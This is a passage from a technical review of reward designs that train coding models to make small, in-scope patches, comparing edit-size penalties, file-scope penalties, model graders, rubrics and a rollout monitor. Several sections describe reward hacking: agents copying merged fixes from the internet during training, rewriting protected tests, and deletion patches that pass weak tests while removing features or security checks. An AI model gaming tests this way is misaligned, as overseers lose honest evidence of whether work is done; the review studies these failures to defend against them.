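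### Similarity to the gold patch

An earlier approach brought size into the reward without running any tests. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B to fix issues from GitHub. Many projects have no ready environment for running tests, and running them is expensive, so they scored each patch by its similarity to the one that developers had merged:

reward = −1 if the output has the wrong format
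reward = similarity(model's patch, gold patch) otherwise

The similarity, computed with a standard Python tool for comparing text, is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two patches. Suppose the gold patch has 100 characters. A patch that contains all of them plus 100 unnecessary ones scores 2 × 100 / (100 + 200), or about 0.67, so the reward discourages extra code. But a patch with a single wrong character scores 0.99 even if that character makes the tests fail, and a correct fix in another place may score close to zero.

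The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size at the time. For this score, the model wrote 500 patches per issue, and the evaluation software ran tests to help choose which one to submit.

The training data also affected how many files the model edited. In early experiments, the prompt contained only the files the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. Wei and colleagues therefore added related files that needed no change.

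*BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward for textual overlap with the gold patch against a reward based on running the code, using the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 35.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the overlap reward and 38.3% with the execution reward. The gap was wider on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, at 13.8% against 19.2%. Overlap is a poor guide to correctness, since 41% of the correct fixes in the paper's SWE-bench analysis had less than 50% token overlap with the gold patch.

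### Formulas that keep the tests

The simplest way to combine tests and size is to subtract one from the other. Zhu and colleagues use

r = 0.1 − e if the repair passes
r = −0.2 if it fails or can't be parsed

where e is the excess edit distance. A passing repair of the same size as the gold patch scores 0.1, and a smaller one scores slightly more.

Ke and colleagues don't need a gold patch, because they compare the correct repairs in a GRPO group with one another. Their method, Edit-Aware GRPO (EA-GRPO), first checks what share of the group passes. Below a threshold α, every correct repair scores 1 and every failure 0, as usual. At or above the threshold, failures still score 0, but a correct repair with edit cost c scores

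r = 1 − β × σ((c − mean(c)) / std(c))

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct repairs, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore always less than the weight β. With β = 0.05, a correct repair scores more than 0.95, however long it is. The threshold is meant to keep the penalty from interfering while the model is still learning to fix a bug at all.

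Multiplication is a third option. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, train a model to make changes to Rust functions taken from real pull requests. They multiply an execution score E by a similarity score S:

E = 0.2 × b + 0.4 × p_old + 0.4 × p_new
S = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_dev)

Here b is 1 if the code builds and 0 if it doesn't, p_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. D is the size of an edit, calculated as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1) for both the model's edit and the developers' edit. If the two edits are the same size, S is 1/1.33, or 0.75. Because D multiplies characters by lines, S falls quickly as the model's edit grows. If the model changes about ten times as many characters and ten times as many lines as the developers did, S is about 0.03.

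Li and colleagues apply the penalty less directly. They first train a separate reward model to predict a target score for each patch:

target = w₁ × applies + w₂ × test pass rate − γ × min(η × size, cap)

The term "applies" is 1 if the patch can be applied to the code and 0 if it can't, and the other symbols are fixed weights. Once a patch is long enough to reach the cap, more lines don't increase the penalty. The coding model then trains against the predictions with PPO, the method from which GRPO derives.

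Their reward model takes only the diff as input, not the issue, so its score can't reflect whether a long patch answers a large request. The coding model still solved more of SWE-bench Verified with this version (40.7%) than with one that also took the issue as input (39.4%).

| Reward | What size is compared with | Score of a very long correct change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The gold patch | Below a failure once the excess passes 0.3 |
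| Ke and colleagues | Other correct repairs in the group | At least 1 − β, well above a failure |
| Zhong and colleagues | The developers' change | Close to 0 |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing, since the penalty uses absolute size | Full score minus a fixed maximum |

### The same bug under two rewards

Suppose four rollouts attempt one bug, three of them pass, and the passing repairs have excess edit distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Under the subtraction formula, they score 0.1, 0 and −0.3, while the failed repair scores −0.2. The correct repair with the largest excess therefore scores below the failed one. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights so that this happens whenever the excess is above 0.3. In their benchmark, about a quarter of frontier models' passing repairs exceeded 0.3.

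In their training runs, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average. The average here is −0.1, so the passing repairs get advantages of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, and the failed one gets −0.1. Training therefore pushes the model away from the long correct repair twice as strongly as from the failed one.

EA-GRPO gives much smaller differences in reward. For example, three correct repairs with edit costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have a mean cost of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.216, so they lie −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39 standard deviations from the mean. The function σ turns these into 0.28, 0.39 and 0.80. With β = 0.05, the rewards are about 0.986, 0.981 and 0.960.

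The shortest and longest repairs differ in reward by only 0.026, far less than the gap between passing and failing. How much this difference affects training depends on the rest of the group, because this version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every repair passes, the edit penalty is the only source of variation, so the standard deviation is about 0.011 and dividing by it enlarges each gap about 90 times. If one attempt fails, the standard deviation rises to about 0.42 and the gaps grow only about 2.4 times.

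| Repair | Reward | Advantage if all three pass | Advantage with one failure added (no threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit cost 0.1 | 0.986 | +0.92 | +0.60 |
| Edit cost 0.2 | 0.981 | +0.47 | +0.59 |
| Edit cost 0.6 | 0.960 | −1.39 | +0.54 |
| Failed | 0 | – | −1.73 |

A group in which every attempt passes, which has no effect under a correctness-only reward, therefore teaches the model about size, and strongly.

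The penalty weight β has no effect when every attempt in a group passes the tests. Each reward is then 1 minus β times a size penalty, so β cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as 0.05. β matters only in groups that contain both passes and failures.

The absolute size of the edits also cancels out. In a 100-line program, edits of 10, 11 and 15 lines (edit costs of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.15) produce the same rewards as edits of 10, 20 and 60 lines (0.1, 0.2 and 0.6), because the formula depends only on each cost's relative position. EA-GRPO therefore keeps favoring smaller repairs after the large rewrites are gone, whereas a penalty on excess edit distance stops doing so at a fixed target, apart from the small bonus for a repair shorter than the gold patch.

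Because it includes partial credit, the multiplied reward can also be higher for no edit than for a correct but somewhat long one. If the model returns the old function unchanged and it still builds, it breaks no existing test and passes no new one, so E is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. S is almost 1, so the reward is about 0.6. A fully correct edit has an E of 1, so its reward equals S, which drops below 0.6 once D_model is about twice D_dev. An edit reaches that point with only about 40% more characters and 40% more lines than the developers changed. The higher reward for no edit may partly explain why the trained model returned about 20% of the functions unchanged.

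### Results on short programs

Ke and colleagues ran the clearest test of an edit penalty, training the same models on the same bugs with and without it. Each cell shows the result of correctness-only training, then that of EA-GRPO.

| Model and language | pass@1 | fix_1@1 | Precise share of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 89.82 → 91.19 | 47.44 → 81.62 | 53% → 90% |
| 7B, Verilog | 68.37 → 68.66 | 8.49 → 68.11 | 12% → 99% |
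| 3B, Python | 80.52 → 79.05 | 34.27 → 67.96 | 43% → 86% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.90 → 52.64 | 18.55 → 37.40 | 39% → 71% |

In all four runs, the penalty greatly increased the share of passing repairs no larger than the gold patch, and these gains are too large and consistent to be chance. The pass rate rose in three runs and fell by 1.5 points in the fourth, but these differences could be chance, except perhaps the smaller model's 4.7-point gain on Verilog.

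The new models are also more precise than the untrained ones, and speculative decoding with them runs about 15% faster on Verilog and 6% faster on Python.

One drawback of the penalty appears only when the model gets several tries. After training with EA-GRPO, the 3B Python model has an 81.09% chance of producing at least one passing repair in ten attempts, which is lower than before training or after correctness-only training. That is only two points above its pass rate for one attempt, so the model seems to make nearly the same repair each time. A user who samples ten repairs and tests them all would be better off without the penalty. The other three runs show no such loss.

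Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They inserted one to ten bugs into each of 4,141 programs and sampled 16 repairs per program during training. The test set had 400 programs, with 20 kinds of bug that were absent from the training data, such as swapping `min` for `max` or `any` for `all`.

| What the reward includes | Tests passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
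|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Adding the edit term to the correctness reward cut the excess by almost three-quarters and raised the pass rate by 4.7 percentage points, or about 19 more of the 400 programs. The paper doesn't report how much the results for this comparison vary across repeated training runs, so the gain in pass rate is less certain than the cut in size.

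The edit-size target worked well on its own because these programs were correct until the researchers changed a few tokens, so a correct repair is nearly always tiny. The target is therefore almost a second test of correctness. It might not help pass rates on tasks where the right change is large.

A reward that included cognitive complexity, intended to encourage simpler code, produced more added complexity than a reward for correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the measure is too coarse for such small repairs. Many unnecessary edits, such as renaming a variable, don't change the number of branches or loops, so the score often can't distinguish a good repair from a bloated one.

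It isn't clear that the edit term makes a model better at fixing bugs than it was before training. In a separate experiment with one bug per program, the untrained model passed 74.5% of the time with an excess of 0.089. After training with the full reward, it passed 75.3% of the time, or three more programs in 400, and its excess fell by 73% to 0.024.

Making smaller edits looks more like a preference than a new skill. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. At rank 64, the excess was 0.051, almost the same as when they trained every weight. Rank 1 was too small, with an excess of 0.166. When they trained larger Qwen3 models, of up to 14 billion parameters, with the full reward, the excess also fell steadily while pass rates held or improved.

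The models also made smaller edits on real bugs in another language, not just on artificial Python bugs. On Defects4J bugs confined to one method, the 4B model's average edit shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens and the 14B model's from 40.3 to 34.5. Pass rates fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0% for the 4B model and from 14.9% to 14.5% for the 14B model. Because these models fix so few of the bugs, we can infer little about more capable ones from these results.

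### Editing code that another model wrote

An edit penalty suits bug repair because the right change is usually small. Real pull requests also add and alter behaviour, so *CROCODIL* tests such a penalty on a wider range of changes. It also covers the common case where one model edits another's code.

Zhong and colleagues had five models write their own versions of functions from Rust projects. Each model then implemented the original pull request's change in every version, including its own. The four open-weight models usually changed less when they edited their own code. This was true in 14 of 16 comparisons, seven of which were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern.

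A model may change another model's code more than its own because it replaces an unfamiliar style with its own. In one example, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` without being asked. But the comparison confounds authorship with task difficulty, because each model contributed only the functions it had written correctly. This left 603 editing tasks based on Qwen3.5 35B's code and 79 based on Olmo3 7B's. The researchers scaled edit sizes within each task, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

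They then used the multiplied reward to train Olmo3 7B, which had made the largest edits of the five models. The training set had only 355 tasks, all on code written by Qwen3.5 35B. The table shows the model before and after training. Its last column covers only the tasks that both versions solved.

| Author of the code | All tests passed | Characters changed, all tasks | Characters changed, both passed |
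|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 16.9% → 19.1% | 413 → 233 | 93 → 74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.2% → 18.4% | 414 → 201 | 157 → 106 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 20.0% → 25.3% | 376 → 221 | 94 → 96 |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 24.1% → 20.3% | 291 → 166 | 106 → 58 (ten tasks or fewer) |

The paper's claim that training roughly halved edit size is based on the average across all tasks, which fell by 41% to 51%. But most of those edits failed their tests. Where both versions succeeded, edits shrank by 20% on Qwen's code and 33% on GPT-OSS's, and grew slightly on Olmo3.1's. The paper's preferred measure, which scales each task separately, shows a reduction for every model's code. Still, a good part of the halving comes from shorter failed edits and unchanged functions, which don't help a reviewer much.

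Pass rates rose on code from every author except Olmo3 7B itself, with the largest gain on Haiku's code, from 12.4% to 20.9%. The reward also gave credit for building and passing tests, and the researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so these gains don't show that penalizing size helps a model pass. A model trained on the execution score alone might have gained as much or more.

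### Choosing the weight and the threshold

Ke and colleagues varied the strength of the EA-GRPO penalty for the 7B model on Python. A threshold of 0 applies the penalty to correct repairs in every group, and a threshold of 1.1 turns it off because no group's pass rate can exceed 100%.

| Threshold α | Weight β | pass@1 | fix_1@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.73 | 81.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06 | 80.27 |
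| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19 | 81.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78 | 77.93 |
| 1.1 | none | 89.82 | 47.44 |

At a weight of 0.05, removing the threshold lowered pass@1 by less than half a point and barely changed fix_1@1. These results don't support their argument that a threshold set too low makes the model neglect correctness.

Group normalization may explain why. A threshold matters only in groups with some failures, because a group with no failures always meets it. In the example with one failure, the three correct repairs would each have an advantage of +0.58 if the threshold switched the penalty off. Without the threshold they have +0.60, +0.59 and +0.54, so the penalty hardly changes the update. With a penalty weight of 0.25 they would have +0.71, +0.64 and +0.37, and training would favour the short repair much more clearly.

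The threshold may therefore protect against a heavy penalty. The lowest pass rate in the table, 85.06%, comes from combining a fairly heavy weight with a lower threshold. But that run changes both settings at once, and the table has no run with a heavy weight and no threshold.

A heavier penalty also didn't make repairs more precise. With the threshold at 0.8, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered pass@1 by 2.4 points and fix_1@1 by 3.7. The share of passing repairs that were precise also fell slightly, from 90% to 88%. Since a stronger penalty shouldn't make successful repairs longer, some of this is probably variation between training runs. The benchmark has only 164 programs, so one point of pass@1 is fewer than two programs. Adding a penalty made a bigger difference than increasing its weight, so a trainer could reasonably start with a light one.

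### Prompts, examples and preferences

Prompting a model to make small changes is easier than training it to, but it worked less well in these experiments. When Ke and colleagues told the untrained 7B model to make minimal changes, its fix_1@1 rose from 60.67 to 66.52 on Python and from 36.70 to 38.00 on Verilog, far below the 81.62 and 68.11 it reached with EA-GRPO. When Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo3 7B a detailed list of things to leave alone, including names, control flow and error handling, its average edit shrank slightly on Qwen's code but grew on GPT-OSS's.

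Frontier models responded better to a similar request in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, where it cut average excess by about a third. Small models may be worse at following such an instruction, or less able to find a small repair. Training with a penalty is most clearly worthwhile for small models. None of these studies measured how much it would help a frontier model that already follows the request.

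A trainer can also teach small edits without reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compared their reward with three other methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to copy the gold repairs.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning had the model write eight repairs per program, kept the ones that passed, and trained it to copy the three smallest.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) took the smallest and largest passing repairs and trained the model to prefer the smallest.

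The table shows results on bug types seen in training and on new types. The last column shows scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
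| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained to copy gold repairs learned to undo particular kinds of bug. It fixed those almost perfectly, but it failed more than half the time on new kinds and lost nearly half its score on general programming. Its tiny excess in diff size was measured only on the repairs that passed, which leaves out the many that failed.

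DPO and reinforcement learning had similar pass rates on new bugs, but reinforcement learning produced roughly half as much excess and was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. Its extra attempts in training don't explain the smaller excess. When it used eight repairs per program, as DPO did, instead of 16, its excess was still only 0.030, although its pass rate fell to 76.3%.

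The likely difference is that reinforcement learning scores the model's current repairs throughout training, so it can correct new habits as they appear, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs that the model wrote at the start. DPO was also less stable in the experiment with one bug per program. Its excess was very small, at 0.013, but it passed only 64.0% of the time, about ten points less than the untrained model.

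### From functions to repositories

Except for *BOOSTAPR*, the positive results come from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that rewrite single functions or short programs. *BOOSTAPR* uses a 32-billion-parameter model that writes patches for whole repositories. The full method, which includes a capped edit penalty, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.8% to 40.7%, so such a penalty is at least compatible with a large improvement. In the *BOOSTAPR* experiments, Li and colleagues varied the reward model's inputs, its training objective and how it divides credit among lines, but they didn't remove the edit penalty or compare patch sizes, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

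The formulas don't all carry over equally well to whole repositories. Zhu and colleagues divide an edit by the length of the function. Rewriting a ten-line function can produce an excess of 0.5 or more, but dividing the same edit by the length of a 100,000-line repository would give an excess of around 0.0001, making the penalty negligible. Dividing by the length of the edited file would make the penalty depend on how the project splits its code into files. EA-GRPO avoids both problems because any common divisor cancels within a group, and *CROCODIL* avoids them by comparing the edit with the developers' own.

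A penalty that compares an agent's edit with the developers' edit needs a rule for which lines to count. SWE-bench's gold patches leave out the developers' tests, so counting the tests an agent adds can make its edit look too large. A trainer could count only source code, or include the developers' tests in the comparison.

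## Can a reward limit which files an agent touches?

A reward can discourage an agent from changing files outside its task if the trainer can tell which files the task needs. The trainer can list in advance a few files that no agent should touch. For the rest, the trainer has to rely on the gold patch, which shows only one place where the fix could go, or on a judgment about each change. Xiaomi has trained coding models with a grader that takes scope into account, but no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of limiting which files an agent touches.

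An edit penalty counts changed lines without regard to where they are, so it doesn't limit which files an agent touches. Suppose one agent fixes a bug by adding fifty lines to the module that contains it. Another fixes it by changing two lines, one to call a function that exists only in recent versions of Python and one to raise the required version in the project's build file. Both patches pass the tests, and an edit penalty favours the second, although people on older versions of Python can no longer install the next release. A one-line change to a shared interface can do similar damage. Changing a function's default setting changes the behaviour of all the code that relies on the default, including code in other projects that the tests never run.

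The table compares four ways to make the reward depend on scope.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | Legitimate changes it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected paths | A list of files, written in advance | Edits to tests, build files and other files known to be sensitive | A required update to a listed file |
| Penalty for files outside the gold patch | A gold patch for every task | Edits to any file the developers left alone | A correct fix in another file |
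| A model that judges each change | A capable grading model and the computing time to run it | Changes that don't serve the request, even in the right file | Necessary changes whose purpose isn't clear from the request |
| A monitor that reads the whole rollout | Logs of the agent's actions and a list of suspicious patterns | Conduct that leaves no trace in the diff | Ordinary research that looks like a shortcut |

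### Protected paths: restore or reject

A grader can restore a protected file before it runs the tests, or it can reject any patch that touches the file. *Maco-RL* (2026) restores protected test files before checking a repository fix. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) penalizes the edit instead. Its default reward is −1 for a prohibited edit, −0.5 for code that doesn't compile and +1 for code that passes every test.

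Restoring a file removes the gain from editing it but doesn't discourage the edit. An agent that fixes the bug and also rewrites a protected test gets the same reward as one that only fixes the bug. If the grader instead rejects the patch, the first agent scores −1, which is lower than the score for code that doesn't compile, so training pushes it to leave the test alone.

Rejection also does more harm when the list is wrong. For example, a rule against touching the test folder would have rejected every human fix in SWE-bench, because they all came with test changes. A trainer could restore the tests and reject only edits to files that no task in the set should change. Neither rule affects an unnecessary edit to an ordinary module, because that module wouldn't be on the list.

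### Penalizing files outside the gold patch

A file-scope penalty based on the gold patch covers the whole repository without a list. One simple version is

reward = 1 − w × (changed files outside the gold patch / all changed files) if the tests pass
reward = 0 if they fail

where w sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a program crashed when it exported the record of a user with no name, and the developers fixed this in `export.py` by writing an empty string in place of the missing name. An agent could instead fix it in `models.py`, where the program defines a user's name, so that a missing name always becomes an empty string. Both fixes take two lines and pass the tests. The second may be better, since it also protects other code that uses the name.

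Four rollouts attempt the bug, with w = 0.5. The average reward is 0.5625, and the advantage is the reward minus that average.

| Patch | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fix in `export.py` | 1 | +0.44 |
| Correct fix in `models.py` | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Correct fix in `export.py`, plus an unneeded change to `settings.py` | 0.75 | +0.19 |
| Failed attempt in `export.py` | 0 | −0.56 |

Training discourages the clean fix in `models.py` and reinforces the patch with the unneeded change, which is the opposite of the penalty's purpose. This happens because the formula doesn't distinguish between a fix in a different location and an unnecessary edit.

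A lighter penalty helps only in some groups. With w = 0.1, the `models.py` fix has an advantage of about +0.19 in this group, so training still reinforces it. But in a group with only the three correct patches, dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, just as it cancels the penalty weight in EA-GRPO. The `models.py` fix then has an advantage of −1.22 whether w is 0.1 or 0.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives this magnification of small differences as a reason not to divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, lowering w also reduces the penalty's effect on the advantage.

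It isn't clear how often a file-scope penalty would apply to correct fixes. Li and colleagues found that many correct fixes share little text with the gold patch, but such fixes can still edit the same file. A trainer could measure this before training by counting how many passing rollouts edit none of the gold patch's files.

No published training run on repository tasks appears to use this penalty. The closest rule is in *AiXapply* (2026), which trains a small model on a much narrower task, inserting an already-written edit into a complete file. Its reward compares the result with the correct file and deducts for wrong lines inside the region that should change (weight 0.25) and for lines changed outside it (weight 0.35). This works because the edit itself determines where the changes belong, which an issue report seldom does.

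Trainers who insert bugs into working code also know where the repair belongs. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used that knowledge to choose examples for supervised training, before any reinforcement learning. At each step, a teacher model proposed several actions, and a scoring program with access to the hidden repair picked one. The score rose when an action improved the test results, moved closer to the functions that the relevant tests exercise, or proposed an edit in line with the hidden repair. It fell for long or repetitive actions. The model therefore learned from examples that moved toward the right part of the code. However, the score combined many criteria, and an example can reach the right function and still change too much code there.

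### Rewarding the search for the right files

Some training runs reward an agent for finding the right files, which is a different aim from leaving the other files alone. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that gives failed rollouts partial credit for their file search. The credit is an F2 score, which combines precision P (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) with recall R (the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved):

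F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This score gives more weight to recall than to precision. If two files are relevant and the agent retrieves only one of them, P is 1, R is 0.5 and the score is 0.56. If it retrieves both along with two irrelevant files, P is 0.5, R is 1 and the score is 0.83. That makes sense for search, because an agent often has to read a file to find out that it's irrelevant. If the same formula were applied to edited files, an agent that changed both relevant files and two irrelevant ones would still get a reward of 0.83.

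*CodeGrep* (2026) trains a separate search-only agent that passes the files it finds to a coding agent. Its score gives more weight to precision because irrelevant files clutter the coding agent's context. A precision-weighted score would suit edits better, but it would still need a list of correct files, so it would have the same trouble with the fix in `models.py`.

### A model that judges each change

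A grading model can accept a fix in an unexpected place if it can determine why the fix works. Xiaomi's grader uses five criteria, including minimality and avoiding unintended effects outside the task. It works in a shared folder that contains the task description, the repository, all the patches in the group and their test results, and it can run its own tests.

The ranking then changes the advantages. Each passing patch gets a quality factor f between 0 and 1, and the formula is

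new advantage = λ × f × old advantage

where λ is the same for every passing patch in the group and keeps the sum of their advantages unchanged. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5. Two of them stay within the task and get f = 1, while the other two change unrelated files and get f = 0.5. Then λ = 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33, and the advantages become +0.67 for the first pair and +0.33 for the second. The failures stay at −0.5. (The factors here are invented, and in practice Xiaomi caps λ.)

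A correct patch therefore keeps a positive advantage even if the grader gives its scope a low score. If the grader wrongly marked down the fix in `models.py`, training would reinforce that fix less but wouldn't discourage it, as the file-scope penalty did. The drawback is that training also reinforces patches that do go beyond the task, though less strongly.

The published results don't show how much the scope criterion contributes, because the grader applies all five criteria together. Grading is also expensive. It took 12.7% (about $330,000) of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model, although that figure includes grading for other kinds of tasks.

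Xiaomi also uses a more direct check in training, but for office-style tasks, where an agent works with documents, databases and business software. Part of the grading is whether the agent made unintended changes to unrelated files or databases. This check is easier to write for these tasks because Xiaomi builds each workspace itself and can restore it to a known starting state. Xiaomi's report doesn't compare training with and without the check.

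Other researchers include scope in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade a patch without running it. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent explores the repository as it was before the change and writes criteria for that task. Some criteria concern which files and functions the patch edits and how localized the edits are. Others cover weakened tests, unrelated changes and new dependencies. The agent doesn't see the gold patch, so the rubric has no built-in preference for the files the developers chose to edit. The gold patch's size is used only to help set the number of criteria.

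A rubric can still favour one location. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) has a model write the rubric and tells it to tie each criterion to exact file paths, names or other text in the problem description. If the user's report of the crash mentions `export.py`, a criterion might require a change there, and the fix in `models.py` would lose points. Users usually name the place where they saw the failure, which may not be where the fault is.

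Judging scope is harder still when the request is short. In CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers, the median description has 390 characters and the median reference change has 181 lines. *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares it with public benchmarks whose descriptions are three to eight times as long, though their changes are only 7 to 10 lines. A 390-character request leaves out most of what a 181-line change needs, so a strict judge could mark necessary work as out of scope. The reward for Composer 2 covers correctness, succinctness and sound engineering, but the report describes no term for which files the agent changes.

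### Monitoring the whole rollout

A diff can't show that an agent copied its fix from the internet. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that the Qwen team added to the training of a Qwen-Turbo model to catch such shortcuts. The monitor checks the agent's commands, network and version-control activity, file reads and edits, and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a web page that shows the merged fix. A match triggers a penalty on the tokens involved.

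During training, a reviewing agent periodically inspects recent rollouts, mainly those that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list.

The team then used three SWE-bench variants to test models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is clean if it didn't trigger the monitor and flagged if it did.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Flagged passes, without → with monitor |
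|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

The ordinary test score, which counts both kinds of pass, fell from 68.8% to 61.1% on average. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded the monitor made the model worse. But without the monitor, more than half of the passes on SWE-bench Verified came from flagged rollouts.

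The same monitor shaped the training and measured the result, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts that it misses and counts as clean passes. The regular reviews reduce this risk but don't remove it. The size of the gain also depends on when training stopped, because the unmonitored model's clean pass rate dropped sharply late in its run.

The patterns the team lists mostly concern leaked solutions, so the results are good evidence that a reward can change how an agent behaves, but little evidence about file-scope penalties. A model could stop looking up fixes and still edit as many unrelated files as before. The monitor records which files the agent edits, so a trainer could add a pattern for unrelated edits, but this would require the same judgment about scope as any other method.

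A monitor can also penalize legitimate work. Developers often read a project's history to learn why a line exists, or look up a known problem in a library they use. In the team's earlier analysis, 21% of rollouts searched the repository's history, and those rollouts passed slightly less often than average. A pattern that flagged every such search would discourage a useful habit as well as the occasional attempt to find the answer.

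### FrontierCode's scope checks

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with the most detailed published checks on patch scope. Its 150 tasks test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and set the standards for their own repositories. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, makes the coding agent Devin.

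A scope check in FrontierCode can combine three kinds of limit:

- **Files:** which files the agent may change, may not change or must delete.
- **Size:** how many lines or files the patch may change, and how much the code may grow.
- **Meaning:** whether the change stays in a particular part of a file, such as one function, as judged by a language model.

The maintainer decides which checks are blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it passes all the tests. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The announcement doesn't break down the failures, so these scores don't show how often models failed on scope. Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

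Because a maintainer sets the limits for each task, the limits can allow solutions that limits based on a gold patch would exclude. For the export bug, the maintainer could permit changes to both `export.py` and `models.py` but not `settings.py`. The task authors also have to write a second valid solution that differs from their first, and if the checks reject it, the checks are too strict.

A general rule about which files an agent may touch wouldn't suit every task. In one of the published tasks, the agent must add a logging function to a C++ project and use it for every warning in the codebase, so a correct patch has to touch every file that prints one. The task's guidelines also require tests to be registered in `test/CMakeLists.txt`, a build file. A low limit on the number of files would fail a correct patch, and so might a ban on editing build files.

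This care is hard to scale up. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, though only part of that time went into scope. At the same rate, a training set as large as *SWE-Universe* would take over 32 million hours.

Cognition presents FrontierCode as an evaluation. It doesn't plan to release the tasks, but it invites other developers to have their models tested. The company's own training may use something similar. In October 2025, Teo, Jha and colleagues reported in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that they had trained a coding model with tests, rubrics for code quality and approach, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser. They added the rubrics because models trained only on tests tend to write verbose code with too much error handling. A rubric for "approach" could include scope, but they don't mention limiting which files the model may change.

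## What goes wrong when small changes are rewarded?

A size penalty favors the smaller of two passing changes. This is a mistake if the smaller change passes only because the tests are weak, or if the task calls for a large change. Researchers in automated program repair ran into the first problem years before language models could write patches.

### Patches that delete the problem

GenProg, a repair system for C programs, makes variants of a faulty program and searches for one that passes every test. It was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects.

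For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches produced the right output even on the tests used to accept them. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, not what it printed. The other 18 defects had patches that did pass. Of these 110 passing patches, 5 were correct, according to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016).

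Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 patches were equivalent to a single deletion, either removing a line or block or making the program return or exit early. If a feature crashes and the tests hardly use it, removing the feature stops the crash and can still pass the tests. Some of these patches also removed security checks and opened the program to buffer overflows.

To show how little the search was contributing, the researchers built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return`. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. A deletion is occasionally the right fix, but usually it isn't. *Astor* (2018) describes a Java version called jKali, and *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated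 Program Repair* (2020) found that only 2 of 52 generated patches were correct.

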